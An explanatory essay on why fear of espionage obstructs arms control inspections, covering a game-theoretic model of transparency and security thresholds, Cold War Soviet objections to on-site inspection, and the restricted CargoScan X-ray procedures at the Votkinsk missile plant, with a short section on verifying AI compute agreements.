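# Fear of espionage in arms verification, and information barriers as a remedy

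## Why inspection and espionage are hard to separate

In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives a similar definition. Some of this information exists only inside the other side's bases, factories and laboratories, and people who go there to check one thing will usually learn others. Governments have long treated this as a reason to keep inspectors out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman recount that Britain rejected inspections of its armed forces for this reason between the world wars, and they find the same worry in virtually every Cold War arms negotiation.

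Counting warheads is the simplest example of the difficulty. A long-range missile can carry several, each inside a re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. To count them, an inspector has to look at the front end of the missile with the outer casing off, and can then also see how the builders shaped and packed the re-entry vehicles. START, the treaty on long-range nuclear forces that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, let the host cover the front section before the inspectors looked. In return, the U.S. Department of State's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol* let inspectors keep the edge of the silo in continuous view while crews prepared the missile, so that nobody could secretly remove a warhead first. But a cover that hides a design might also hide an extra warhead. For the Russian SS-25 missile, the procedures published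 by the U.S. Department of Defense came to include extra measurements of the cover, with visual checks and seals, to confirm that crews had fitted it just as they had at an earlier demonstration.

How much an inspector needs to see depends on what the parties have promised. START inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the maximum for its type. Under the later New START treaty, they checked the actual number, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last binding arrangement for openness about American and Russian strategic forces, as Rakotoarimanga notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (2026).

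The *host* is the party whose site, weapon or computer system is under inspection, and the *inspector* is the party or international body that does the checking. In a treaty between two rivals, each state is both, and UNIDIR describes a rule of reciprocity under which a state that wants deep access to the other side must expect to grant as much. Verification often starts from a *declaration*, in which the host lists what it has and where. *On-site inspection* is checking by people or equipment at the host's facility. For instance, the U.S. Department of State's *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* for START let inspectors confirm the numbers and types of items the host had declared for a site, and that nothing else of the kind was there. *National technical means* are a state's own remote monitoring, chiefly by satellite, which doesn't require the host to grant access.

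*Collateral information* is whatever an inspection reveals beyond the answer to the compliance question. The word was in use by 1951, when CIA analysts considered what each side would learn from a mutual count of armed forces. Their list, which Coe and Vaynman quote, included economic conditions, the quality of weapons, standards of training and the upkeep of equipment. The analysts then tried to estimate which side would gain more.

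### What a host has to lose

Weapon designs are the obvious secret that inspections can expose, and searching for a banned weapon often puts a permitted weapon's design at risk. In the 1980s a single Soviet plant made both the SS-20 missile, which American negotiators wanted to ban, and the SS-25, which was to stay in production. Opening every canister that left the plant would have shown American inspectors whether it was still producing SS-20s, but it would also have shown them the SS-25.

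A cover or screen can hide a weapon's design from inspectors, but not the location of the site they visit. According to a paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963, the main Soviet worry about inspections was that access "might yield additional target information" and so help the United States strike Soviet weapons.

Inspection can also expose a country's weaknesses, which it may want to hide from friends as well as enemies. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers worried especially about France, because Britain had guaranteed French security against Germany. An inspection that exposed British unreadiness would have shown the French that the guarantee was worth little.

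An inspection can expose a company's trade secrets, which a competitor can exploit even in peacetime. It can also expose military or intelligence work that has nothing to do with the treaty but shares a building, base or staff with what the inspectors came to see. In 1984 the office of the US Secretary of Defense favoured a chemical weapons ban with unimpeded inspection of all military and government-owned sites. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected, because a complaint about chemical weapons would have been enough to open sensitive facilities that had no connection with them. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated" with whatever the treaty limits. Equally long and thorough inspections can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on what else is on the site.

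### Two thresholds

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, cannot be the whole explanation. Arming is expensive, so both rivals should do better by agreeing on limits and keeping the money. A host can relieve the fear of cheating by opening up, since inspectors who may go anywhere at any time would catch a violation quickly. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if opening up did not weaken the host militarily, some workable agreement would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat. Since agreements are rare, opening up must put the host in some military danger.

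Write *p* for the chance that the inspector detects an attempt to arm. The first threshold, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, is the lowest *p* at which cheating stops paying. In their notation, slightly simplified, the host keeps the agreement if

δ[λ + *p*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

The right-hand side is what the host can expect to gain by trying to arm. The attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success raises the host's prospects from *V*, their value after punishment, to *W*, and δ discounts this gain because it comes later. The left-hand side is what the host stands to lose. The agreement creates a value *S* by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and the host forfeits it if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails and the inspector notices. A state that could arm quickly, or gain a great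 deal by arming, therefore needs closer watching.

The second threshold, the security requirement, is the highest *p* that is safe for the host. Above it, the inspector knows enough that attacking or out-arming the host would benefit it more than keeping the agreement. This limit depends on the inspector's incentives, regardless of the host's pride or habits of secrecy. An inspector may sincerely promise not to use what it learns, but it cannot bind itself to that promise. If the first threshold is higher than the second, no level of access satisfies both.

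Here is an example, with made-up numbers, of how this can happen. Suppose the host would gain 30 units by cheating undetected and lose 10 if the inspector caught it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the host's expected gain from cheating is 30(1 − *p*) − 10*p*. This reaches zero at *p* = 0.75, so the inspector needs at least a 75 per cent chance of detection. Satellites alone provide 40 per cent. The rest must come from access to the host's sites, and every ten points gained this way give the inspector a military advantage worth 4 units. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 units to the inspector, which equals the advantage from 25 points of access. The highest safe level of detection is therefore 65 per cent, ten points short of what the inspector needs.

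If a device between the inspector and the secret halved the harm, to 2 units for every ten points of access, the host could allow 50 points. The safe limit would rise to 90 per cent, and any agreement with detection between 75 and 90 per cent would suit both sides. The information barriers that laboratories developed for warhead inspections are an attempt at such a device. Better satellites would also help. If they gave 55 per cent detection unaided, the original 25 points of access would bring the total to 80 per cent, and if they gave 75 per cent, inspectors would not need to visit.

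An information barrier works only if the host trusts it. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) makes "demonstrable control" over information one of the tests of any new monitoring technology. The control must be demonstrable because a filter that halves the leak does not change the host's calculation if the host cannot check it. She also warns that sharper sensors can worsen the bargain, because the same data may be useful for both monitoring and targeting.

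The historical record fits the two thresholds fairly well. Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive on-site inspection. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By the early 1970s satellites could count launchers, the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the SALT I agreement limited silos and submarines rather than the missiles inside them. Satellites were not the only change, though. As Coe and Vaynman note, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which was reason enough to refuse.

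They also calculate that the arms races they study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure is the size of the races in which the trade-off appeared, not an estimate of how much spending the trade-off caused, and other conditions clearly matter. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic politics plays a large part, because a change of leader or unrest creates uncertainty, and a state that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

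### Silos and fermenters

Some technologies make the two thresholds much harder to reconcile than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain this variation with two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and each bit of access does more harm when integration is high, because inspectors can see more that lies outside the agreement.

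Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses missile silos and fermenters to illustrate the contrast. A silo is large, fixed and has no common civilian equivalent, so analysts can count silos in satellite photographs while learning little about the rest of the host's economy. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. To find out which, an inspector has to go inside and perhaps take samples and read production records. The surrounding plant may be full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

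A uranium enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so observing it from outside is not enough to verify how it is used. But enrichment plants are separate from most other industry and from conventional forces, so a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. States have accepted quite intrusive inspections at these plants.

The two properties do not explain every case. Vaynman and Volpe score modern chemical and biological technology identically, as hard to distinguish, isolated within the armed forces, and widespread in civilian industry. Yet the chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological weapons treaty has none. They attribute the difference to industry, because by the 1990s chemical manufacturing was a mature, heavily regulated business with few secrets useful to competitors, while biotechnology firms were guarding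 active research. That is plausible, but it means the outcome depended on the value of particular secrets, which a general measure of integration does not capture.

### Real fear and pretext

A state that is cheating also has good reason to cite the risk of espionage when it refuses an inspection, and to outsiders its refusal looks the same as that of a state that sincerely fears spying. Several kinds of evidence can help to distinguish the two.

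The best evidence is what officials told one another in private. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeyev, head of the Soviet General Staff, opposed inspections of forces in Europe because foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were, which he called "all that shame". Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance was basically an effort to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. Coe and Vaynman interpret this as fear for the military leadership's standing more than for the balance of power. Neither man was describing a hidden violation. However, Shevardnadze had argued against the generals, and his memoir favours his side of the dispute.

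The American retreat from its own inspection demands is also strong evidence that its fear of espionage was sincere. In the early 1980s the United States called for inspections of Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", and over the years it made some inspection proposals that it would not have thought safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. Once Soviet acceptance became a real prospect, the CIA advised doing without on-site inspections altogether, and the negotiators settled for narrower access. The United States had no propaganda advantage to gain from dropping a popular demand just as the Soviets were moving to accept it.

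The pattern of refusals can also help show whether a host's fear of espionage is sincere. A host with secrets to guard should resist inspection where the secrets are and accept it elsewhere. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where its military had little to expose, so ideology alone probably doesn't explain its refusals at home. This test fails when one site could hold both a secret and a violation. In that case, it is worth offering the host a procedure that keeps the secret hidden from inspectors. A sincere host has reason to accept the procedure or identify what it would still reveal, whereas a host that is stalling will need a new objection. However, a sincere host may also refuse because it distrusts the equipment.

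Inspecting states also have pretexts. In 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came directly from seismology. There was genuine doubt about detecting tests, because setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the shock. Opponents of a ban could use that doubt to argue against a treaty by assuming that everything would go well for a state that cheated this way.

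### Terms from computing

Agreements on artificial intelligence would require inspecting computations as well as objects. An AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers learned in training, and whoever copies the weights has the model. A *training run* is the computation that sets the weights. *Inference* is the use of the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. *Compute* is the amount of calculation either takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

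*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on activities that occupy thousands of specialised chips for several months. Much as START did for missile bases, it divides verification into checking that the declared uses of the chips are what the host says they are and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Daley's test case is a rule requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. In both schemes the host would want to keep its models, data and code secret, for reasons familiar from the missile inspections of the 1980s.

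Such proposals often use two tools from cryptography, hashes and commitments. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work out the data from the hash or find other data that match it. Hashes can therefore be used to make a *commitment*, a published value that prevents the owner of hidden data from changing them later unnoticed.

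Suppose a host hashes each line of a secret equipment list and gives the inspector only the hashes. Months later, the inspector asks to see line 40. The host reveals it, and the inspector hashes it again. If the two hashes match, the line has not changed. If the lines are easy to guess, the inspector could hash every likely entry and compare the results, so the host adds a long random string to each line before hashing and reveals the string together with the line. A match doesn't show that the list was accurate to begin with, so the inspector still has to go and look at the equipment on line 40.

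## Soviet objections to on-site inspection, 1946–1987

For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union refused US demands for on-site inspection, but in the 1920s their positions had been reversed. In 1926, as an international commission was preparing a disarmament conference, the US Secretary of State wrote in his instructions that the United States would not tolerate inspection or observation by foreign bodies or individuals. Two years later the Soviet Union proposed a disarmament convention overseen by an international control commission, whose local bodies would have excluded retired officers and the owners of arms factories. After the other powers rejected this, Moscow offered a treaty of partial cuts that allowed on-site inspection where there was a well-founded suspicion of a breach. Most Western states rejected that too.

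Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), in *Verification*, tell this story with some pride. They were Soviet foreign ministry officials writing for UNIDIR soon after Mikhail Gorbachev's government had dropped decades of resistance to inspection. They criticise the old policy quite freely but also defend a good part of it. Moscow may have risked little by making the offers of 1928, since it could expect a refusal.

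### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed international control of atomic energy, with punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that a convention ban the bomb first and that measures to check compliance follow only afterwards, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office.

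Gromyko defended this order by appealing to sovereignty. He told the Security Council that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, according to a March 1947 newspaper report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (Papers Past). Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's plan "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and thought it obscured the basic issue of inspection.

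Soviet cables support some of Smith's suspicion. In November 1946 Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, reported to Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for not mentioning international control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved within two days. But in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Kokeyev and Androsov write, more gently, that Soviet proposals had to let the country catch up in atomic research if Washington refused a complete ban.

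Inspectors with real powers would have found the Soviet atomic bomb programme, and an agreement would have ended it while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet government therefore had sufficient reason to refuse in 1946, even if no inspector would ever have passed on a secret.

### Open Skies

Fear of spying was much more prominent in 1955. On 21 July, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military information and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, so that each could see that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. The proposal became known as Open Skies. At the buffet that evening, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, was completely negative about it, according to Bohlen's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev thought the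 plan was little more than a way to gather intelligence, and he objected that it would leave armaments as they were or even let them grow.

Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war Zhukov would have paid a lot of rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower meant that such knowledge would be reassuring in peacetime, but his example also implied that the same photographs would be useful in an attack.

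According to Kokeyev and Androsov, the Soviet government refused on-site inspection because the United States could have used the locations of Soviet strategic sites to aim its nuclear weapons more accurately. Since the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons, it might then have been able to destroy the Soviet forces in a first strike.

Khrushchev's son Sergei writes in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* (2026) that the Soviet secret was that there was nothing to hide, and that his father thought the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak the country was. This differs slightly from the fear of revealing targets, since a map of targets helps an attacker who has already decided to attack, whereas a count of how few weapons the country has might help him decide. A son's memoir is not the best evidence of what a leader thought, but Llewellyn Thompson,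 the departing American ambassador in Moscow, reached the same conclusion in July 1962. In a telegram printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he reported that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but that "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness".

Despite its objections to inspection, the Soviet government offered in November 1956 to allow aerial photography up to 500 miles on either side of the East–West border in Europe, as Papers Past's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks* reported. This area held the main forces of both alliances, so photographs of it would have given warning of an invasion while leaving most of the Soviet Union out of view. Such an offer could be expected from a government that feared for its strategic sites and was not simply stalling.

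### Full inspection with full disarmament

In September 1959 Khrushchev put a much larger proposal to the UN General Assembly. All states would disarm completely within four years, after which an international body would have free access to everything subject to verification and could use aerial photography. Until then, inspection would grow in step with disarmament. Kokeyev and Androsov present this as a way out of a contradiction. Inspectors needed access to military sites, but while any weapons remained, a hostile state could use what the inspectors learned. The proposal was also convenient for Moscow, which could promise unlimited inspection at a point that might never arrive.

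In July 1961, Khrushchev explained his objections at length to John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser. *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), in the Digital Archive, contains the Soviet minutes. Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would not allow spying on its territory, and that inspections under a nuclear test ban were certain to involve spying "if the inspection groups roam throughout the entire country". Accepting them, he argued, would give the American general staff what it had long sought through proposals for overflights and through the U-2, the high-altitude spy plane that a Soviet missile had brought down the year before. But he said of general disarmament that "when there are no weapons, there is also no espionage", and that every factory and scientific institution could then be open to inspection, with no state having a veto.

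McCloy was concerned about the years in between. Inspectors who watched a country destroy some of its weapons would know how many it had destroyed, but not how many it had left. To work that out, they would also need to know how many it had started with, which meant looking at weapons the country was still keeping. Khrushchev replied that nobody could find every hidden bomb, and that bombs would lose their significance once states had destroyed the missiles and aircraft that carried them. McCloy pointed out that a country could hide missiles too.

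The United States tried to meet the Soviet objection by proposing to divide each country into zones and open them gradually, so that a 30 per cent cut in weapons would expose only 30 per cent of the zones. When Thompson defended this plan in July 1962, Khrushchev answered that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases, and that the Americans knew where they were and could easily arrange to inspect them all. He also used McCloy's reasoning against inspection, arguing that nobody could check a 30 per cent cut without knowing the total.

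### Three inspections or seven

The two sides came closest to agreement in the talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year to each country, and the West asked for 20. By April 1962, according to the joint American and British statement in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1962), Soviet negotiators were rejecting any international inspection inside their country. That December Khrushchev again offered two or three visits.

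The Soviet ambassador in Washington now thought a treaty could be reached because Khrushchev had accepted the principle of inspection and only the number of inspections was in dispute, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman*. Kennedy first replied that eight or ten inspections were required, according to news reports republished by Realtime1960s. The United States then lowered its figure to seven. The two governments also differed over automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on Soviet soil. Moscow offered three, while the West wanted seven and the right to visit each eight times a year.

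Part of the trouble was that Khrushchev believed American officials had already hinted that they would accept the number of inspections he proposed. Kennedy denied this in April 1963, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, and attributed the belief to "an honest misunderstanding". *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, in Papers Past, reported that the Western governments suggested a total of 30 inspections over seven years later that month, slightly more than four a year.

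On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, that he would not accept a single inspection. Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to spy. According to Harriman's account in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev replied that this was like a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat. Khrushchev said the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Yet in the same conversation Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, airfields, ports and major roads in agreed zones, where they could watch for preparations for a surprise attack. When Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, Khrushchev said no.

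Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It required no inspections and left them free to keep testing underground.

Fear of espionage does not easily explain why Khrushchev would accept three inspections a year but not seven. The Western proposal, as Kokeyev and Androsov describe it, allowed each team to inspect 500 square kilometres. Seven visits would have covered 3,500 square kilometres a year and three visits 1,500, in a country of more than 22 million. Khrushchev may have worried that the Americans would choose to inspect tremors near military sites, or about what the teams would see on the way. But if he could accept those risks for three visits, he should have been able to accept them for seven.

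Seismology did not settle how many inspections were needed each year. In an invented example, instruments record 30 doubtful tremors a year, six of which are secret tests. If inspectors choose among the 30 at random and always recognise a test site, three visits have about a 50 per cent chance of exposing at least one test, and seven have about an 83 per cent chance. If only one tremor is a test, the chances are 10 and 23 per cent. Better instruments would shorten the list and raise all these chances, but each government would still have to decide whether 50 per cent is enough. A government that fears only a long series of tests might accept three visits, while one that thinks a single test could upset the military balance would be unhappy with seven.

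According to Daley's summary of her history of the politics of nuclear verification, Nancy Gallagher argues that technical evidence limits the range of plausible answers, since instruments have detection limits and evasion has costs. Within that range, political actors decide how much of the remaining risk they will tolerate and call the result "adequate" verification. In the dispute over muffled underground explosions, opponents and supporters of a test ban both made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

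The bargaining record supports her. New research may account for some of the fall in the American demand from 20 inspections to seven, but no discovery about earthquakes explains why the Soviet offer went from three to none, back to two or three, and then to none again. Kennedy's own officials could not agree on how many inspections were necessary, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

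### Does the weaker side lose more?

The Soviet refusals rested on an argument about unequal strength, which depended on the premise that inspection reveals where a country's forces are and how large they are. This was plainly true of Open Skies and the zonal plan, but much less true of a few visits to the sites of tremors.

The argument also depends on the claim that such exposure hurts the weaker side more. Suppose a state with 20 missiles and a state with 200 each learn the location of 90% of the other's missiles. If the stronger state attacks and destroys every missile it has located, the weaker state has two left. The weaker state has located 180 missiles, but with only 20 of its own it probably can't destroy more than a fraction of them. The seemingly equal exchange of information has made the weaker state vulnerable to a disarming strike and left the stronger one fairly safe.

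A further premise is that nobody can stop the stronger side from using what it learns. Khrushchev used the cat to make, in homely terms, Coe and Vaynman's point that an inspector cannot bind itself to a promise. He did not think that having an international body do the inspecting would solve the problem. He told McCloy that he had learned from the UN's intervention in the Congo not to trust Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General, or any other single administrator, and he demanded that a "troika" of Western, Communist and neutral officials run the control body for a test ban. McCloy replied that the United States had already accepted equal numbers for the two sides on the control commission, and that instruments, not administrators, would determine when a suspicious event had occurred.

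If these premises hold, inspection before parity or disarmament favours the stronger side. In 1955 they were accurate enough to make the Soviet refusal reasonable, but they became less accurate as the United States found other ways to observe Soviet territory. The first U-2 crossed the Soviet border on 4 July 1956, less than a year after Khrushchev had refused Open Skies, and the plane shot down on 1 May 1960 was on the twenty-fourth such mission. Satellites followed. Once the Americans had photographed a missile base, keeping inspectors away no longer hid its location, and Khrushchev told Thompson that the Americans knew where his bases were.

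But in the same conversation Khrushchev said that in photographs his own people had shown him, he could see factories and even aircraft on an airfield but could not tell what the factories made or what the planes were for. An inspector on the ground might have found out. So the U-2 and the satellites weakened the argument about targets without removing every reason for secrecy. They also exposed the Soviet Union's relative weakness, and no American attack followed. That counts against the fear Sergei Khrushchev describes, but only in hindsight.

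Parity is a harder test of the argument, which implies that the objection should fade as the weaker side catches up. Kokeyev and Androsov date the strategic balance to about 1970. Soviet caution was understandable before then, they write, but afterwards "it was an anachronism to retain that position". They attribute its persistence to a bias against on-site inspection that had hardened in the 1950s, when the West insistently demanded it, and to a propaganda contest in which each side tried to outwit the other. They also think the Americans often used Soviet refusals as an excuse to drag out talks they did not want to succeed.

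Kokeyev and Androsov had an interest in making the old policy look outdated, since they were presenting its replacement. Still, the admission goes against their own ministry's record, which makes it more credible. They don't mention that refusing inspection did Moscow fairly little harm in the 1970s, because satellites were enough for the SALT agreements and Washington had stopped insisting on inspectors. Moscow even made an exception in a 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, which provided for access to the sites of explosions but was still unratified when Kokeyev and Androsov wrote.

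### The reversal and the American second thoughts

On 15 January 1986 the Soviet Union published a programme for eliminating nuclear weapons that accepted on-site inspection and offered to agree on any other verification measures. Later that year it accepted inspections under the Stockholm document on military confidence-building in Europe. In December 1987 it signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range and provided for inspectors to confirm their elimination. In 1988 Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the UN that common sense could be stronger than "mystical fear before the wide open door of a nuclear arsenal".

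The military balance had not suddenly changed in 1985, so it cannot explain why the Soviet Union accepted inspection when it did. Kokeyev and Androsov credit a new generation of politicians, who concluded that the country could not base its security on military methods alone and that the gap between its words and its deeds had made others doubt its sincerity. They also cite a more practical benefit, access to American nuclear facilities in return. Parity probably made inspection an acceptable risk, and new leaders decided to take it despite resistance from generals such as Akhromeyev.

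Reciprocal access was less welcome in Washington, and at this stage the Americans retreated from "anytime, anywhere" inspection. The treaty as signed allowed each side to make surprise visits to the other's missile sites but to keep a permanent watch at only one missile production plant. In the United States this was a contractor's factory, Hercules Plant One in Magna, Utah, where Soviet inspectors were to stay until 2001.

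The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* counted 133 Soviet and East European sites for American inspectors to visit, against 26 in the United States and Western Europe for Soviet inspectors. In May 1988 the Americans were rehearsing how to host these inspectors. Their escorts included counterintelligence officers, and one drill covered a Soviet inspector who asked to defect. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the new On-Site Inspection Agency, said the biggest problem in the rehearsals was security at the American installations, where there were too many guards and they stood too close. His agency relaxed the procedures but still intended to "protect what's not in the treaty".

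This unease does not fit the Soviet argument well, because the United States was not the weaker side in 1988 or in 1926. A strong country may have little fear that an inspection will invite a first strike but still want to hide some designs, factories and unrelated military work from a rival. Meanwhile, some conservatives in the Senate complained that the treaty let American inspectors see too little, and said any further agreement would need far stricter monitoring.

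## The X-ray dispute at the Votkinsk missile plant, 1990

The Soviet factory in Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled both the SS-20 and the SS-25. The INF Treaty barred it from producing any more SS-20s, but SS-25s left the factory in closed canisters big enough to hold an SS-20. American inspectors needed to know which missile was inside without getting a close look at the SS-25.

The American solution was CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar. According to the official American history of the inspections, on the Federation of American Scientists website, it measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage (the second rocket section to fire). The two governments agreed in December 1989 on what the machine could scan. Less than three months later, Soviet officials refused to let the Americans use it.

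### Watching the gate

The permanent watch at one missile plant in each country was called *portal monitoring* because the inspectors, who lived nearby, checked what came out of the gate. The American side had particularly insisted on this, according to National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. In July 1988 a team of 19 Americans went to Votkinsk, according to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, and Soviet inspectors began work at Magna.

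According to the official history on FAS, the Special Verification Commission, which the treaty had created to settle disputes, spent much of its first 18 months on practical questions from both gates. The answers went into the long *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in Geneva on 21 December 1989.

At Votkinsk, one road and one rail line passed through the gate. If the host declared that a railcar held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20, the inspectors could look inside the car, measure the canister and X-ray it. The host had to open any other railcar 14 metres or longer, so it could not avoid the X-ray by declaring a missile as something else. The inspectors had a separate right to ask the host to open the front of a canister.

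At Magna, by contrast, the United States let the Soviet inspectors see and measure every missile stage above a certain size, and in return they installed no X-ray machine. Either country could end this arrangement, after which the Soviet Union could bring in its own scanner. American officials evidently worried about X-rays of their own missiles too, since the memorandum required that this scanner's resolution be no better than 10 millimetres, whereas CargoScan's was 7.2. An image that coarse would still show how big a rocket stage was, and the limit was presumably meant to keep it from showing much else. The United States would also have been entitled to a description of the features that kept the scanner from imaging excluded parts of a missile.

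The equipment already in place was just as unequal. In June 1989 the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans had 28 television cameras at Votkinsk and the Soviets had four at Magna. The Americans measured vehicles with an infrared scanner linked to a computer, while the Soviets used a long pole with black and white stripes.

### What CargoScan could see

Annex V of the memorandum set the limits of the X-ray image. The railcar passed sideways through a narrow, upright beam, and sensors on the far side recorded the missile's profile line by line. The permitted image covered the cylindrical part of the second stage, which was 307 centimetres long, plus a margin of 25 centimetres at the end where the scan began and 7 at the other, for a total of 339 centimetres. The rest of the missile, including the front section, stayed out of the image.

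The annex also limited the image to the areas more than 69.5 centimetres above or below the missile's centre line, out to the surface of the canister. Inspectors therefore saw one strip along the top of the stage and one along the bottom, but not the band 139 centimetres high between them.

The strips were enough to measure the stage. Its upper and lower edges gave the diameter. The length came from four points, two in each strip, where the curved ends of the motor casing crossed the 69.5-centimetre lines. The host had to ensure that all four points appeared in the image, away from its extreme edges, where the quality might be poor. This requirement also protected the inspectors. If the host gave them the wrong position for the stage, the image would lack the four points, and they could repeat the scan.

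Before each scan, Soviet escorts fixed markers to the outside of the railcar to show where the beam should turn on and off. They told the inspectors how high to set the machine's sensors so that it would record only the two strips, and then confirmed the setting. They could also place a shield over the off-limits parts of the missile to keep the X-rays from reaching them.

Both sides then checked that a set of small radiation detectors read zero, and tested two, picked at random, with a known dose. The escorts attached the detectors to the side of the railcar nearest the X-ray source, some inside the permitted area and some outside. The inspectors pulled the railcar past the source, switching the beam on at the first marker and off at the second. At the speeds in the memorandum, the scan took about 20 seconds.

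Afterwards the two sides read the detectors. If the scan had gone beyond the permitted area, the inspectors had to erase the image while the escorts watched, repeat the scan and explain the incident in their monthly report. If the image was acceptable, they stored it permanently at the gate and printed two copies. An inspector and an escort signed each copy.

These rules made CargoScan an early form of information filter. It gave the inspectors an image that showed mostly the outline of the stage. It never collected the secret, so nobody could later recover the middle of the stage by stealing the file or processing the image. Later electronic information barriers for warheads take in secret measurements and release only an agreed answer.

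Both sides could check for themselves where the beam had gone. The inspectors controlled the railcar and the beam, the host marked the boundaries, and both sides read the detectors and kept them under joint control between scans. Erasure was probably the weakest point for the host. When a scan strayed outside the boundaries, an American machine held a forbidden image for a while, and the escorts had to trust that pressing "erase" removed every copy.

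The memorandum does not explain why the middle of the stage was off limits. The most likely reason is that an X-ray through the centre might have shown how the fuel was shaped. In many solid-fuel rockets, the propellant surrounds a hollow channel whose shape affects how the thrust changes as the fuel burns. An X-ray through the outer few centimetres would show little of that shape.

### What the equipment could do

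A device can also collect information that has nothing to do with the agreed procedure. The memorandum therefore listed the equipment for each gate, in many cases down to the model numbers of printers and lamps. The host received an inventory at least ten days before each shipment, examined the cargo, and could watch the inspectors install, test and operate everything. If a device was found at any stage to be capable of functions the treaty did not require, it had to leave the country, even if nobody had used those functions. The inspectors' radios could work on only one agreed frequency.

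The rules for equipment that visiting inspectors carried were similarly strict. If the inspectors could not persuade their escorts that an item was appropriate, it went back to the aircraft or into locked storage, and both team leaders sent written opinions to their authorities.

A test of what a device *can* do is much harder to apply to a computer than to a tape measure, because a computer can run any program loaded onto it. The approved list for Votkinsk included several computers and magnetic-tape drives, and the memorandum did not say in detail what software they could run.

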